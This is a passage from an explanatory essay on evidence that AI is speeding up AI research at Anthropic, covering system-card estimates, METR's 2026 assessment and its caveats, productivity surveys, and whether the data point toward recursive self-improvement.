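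Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration that Anthropic could attribute to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times.

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval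 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

This result weakens Naam's argument that progress hadn't accelerated, at least for Anthropic. It conflicts less clearly with the Opus 5.5 card. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is a large effect but less than twofold.

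The estimate also depends heavily on the method of analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, so it could rise quickly while broader abilities lagged.

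Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing this evidence could show others how to go faster. Hanson expects that innovations would spread through the whole economy, but that depends partly on how long companies can keep them secret.

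Individual researchers report much larger gains than Anthropic as a whole seems to have made. In informal polls, the company's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

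Arithmetic explains some of this gap. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR calculated in a July 2026 note that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code makes her about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). The figure would be lower if AI mainly added unimportant code or wrote more lines to do the same job.

METR compared the average pace before and after October 2025, which shows that progress sped up but not that it will keep speeding up. Evidence of compounding would be a pace that rises again with each new model, without faster growth in chips or staff. METR found that AI's contribution was growing and saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than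 a year away. But Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can settle the long-run outcome. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after looks explosive, but capability would still be finite on every date if that pattern continued forever.

These measurements all concern automated research in general. Anthropic's staff used Claude mainly as an assistant, and none of the figures measures an AI examining its own weights and redesigning how it thinks, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. The growth models cover both processes, because r and the generation time apply whether or not the researcher understands itself. A system that could rewrite its own weights to become generally more capable wouldn't have to wait for a training run, so its generation time might be minutes instead of months. The weight edits researchers have made so far change particular facts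 and habits, and nobody has shown that such edits can replace the training run.
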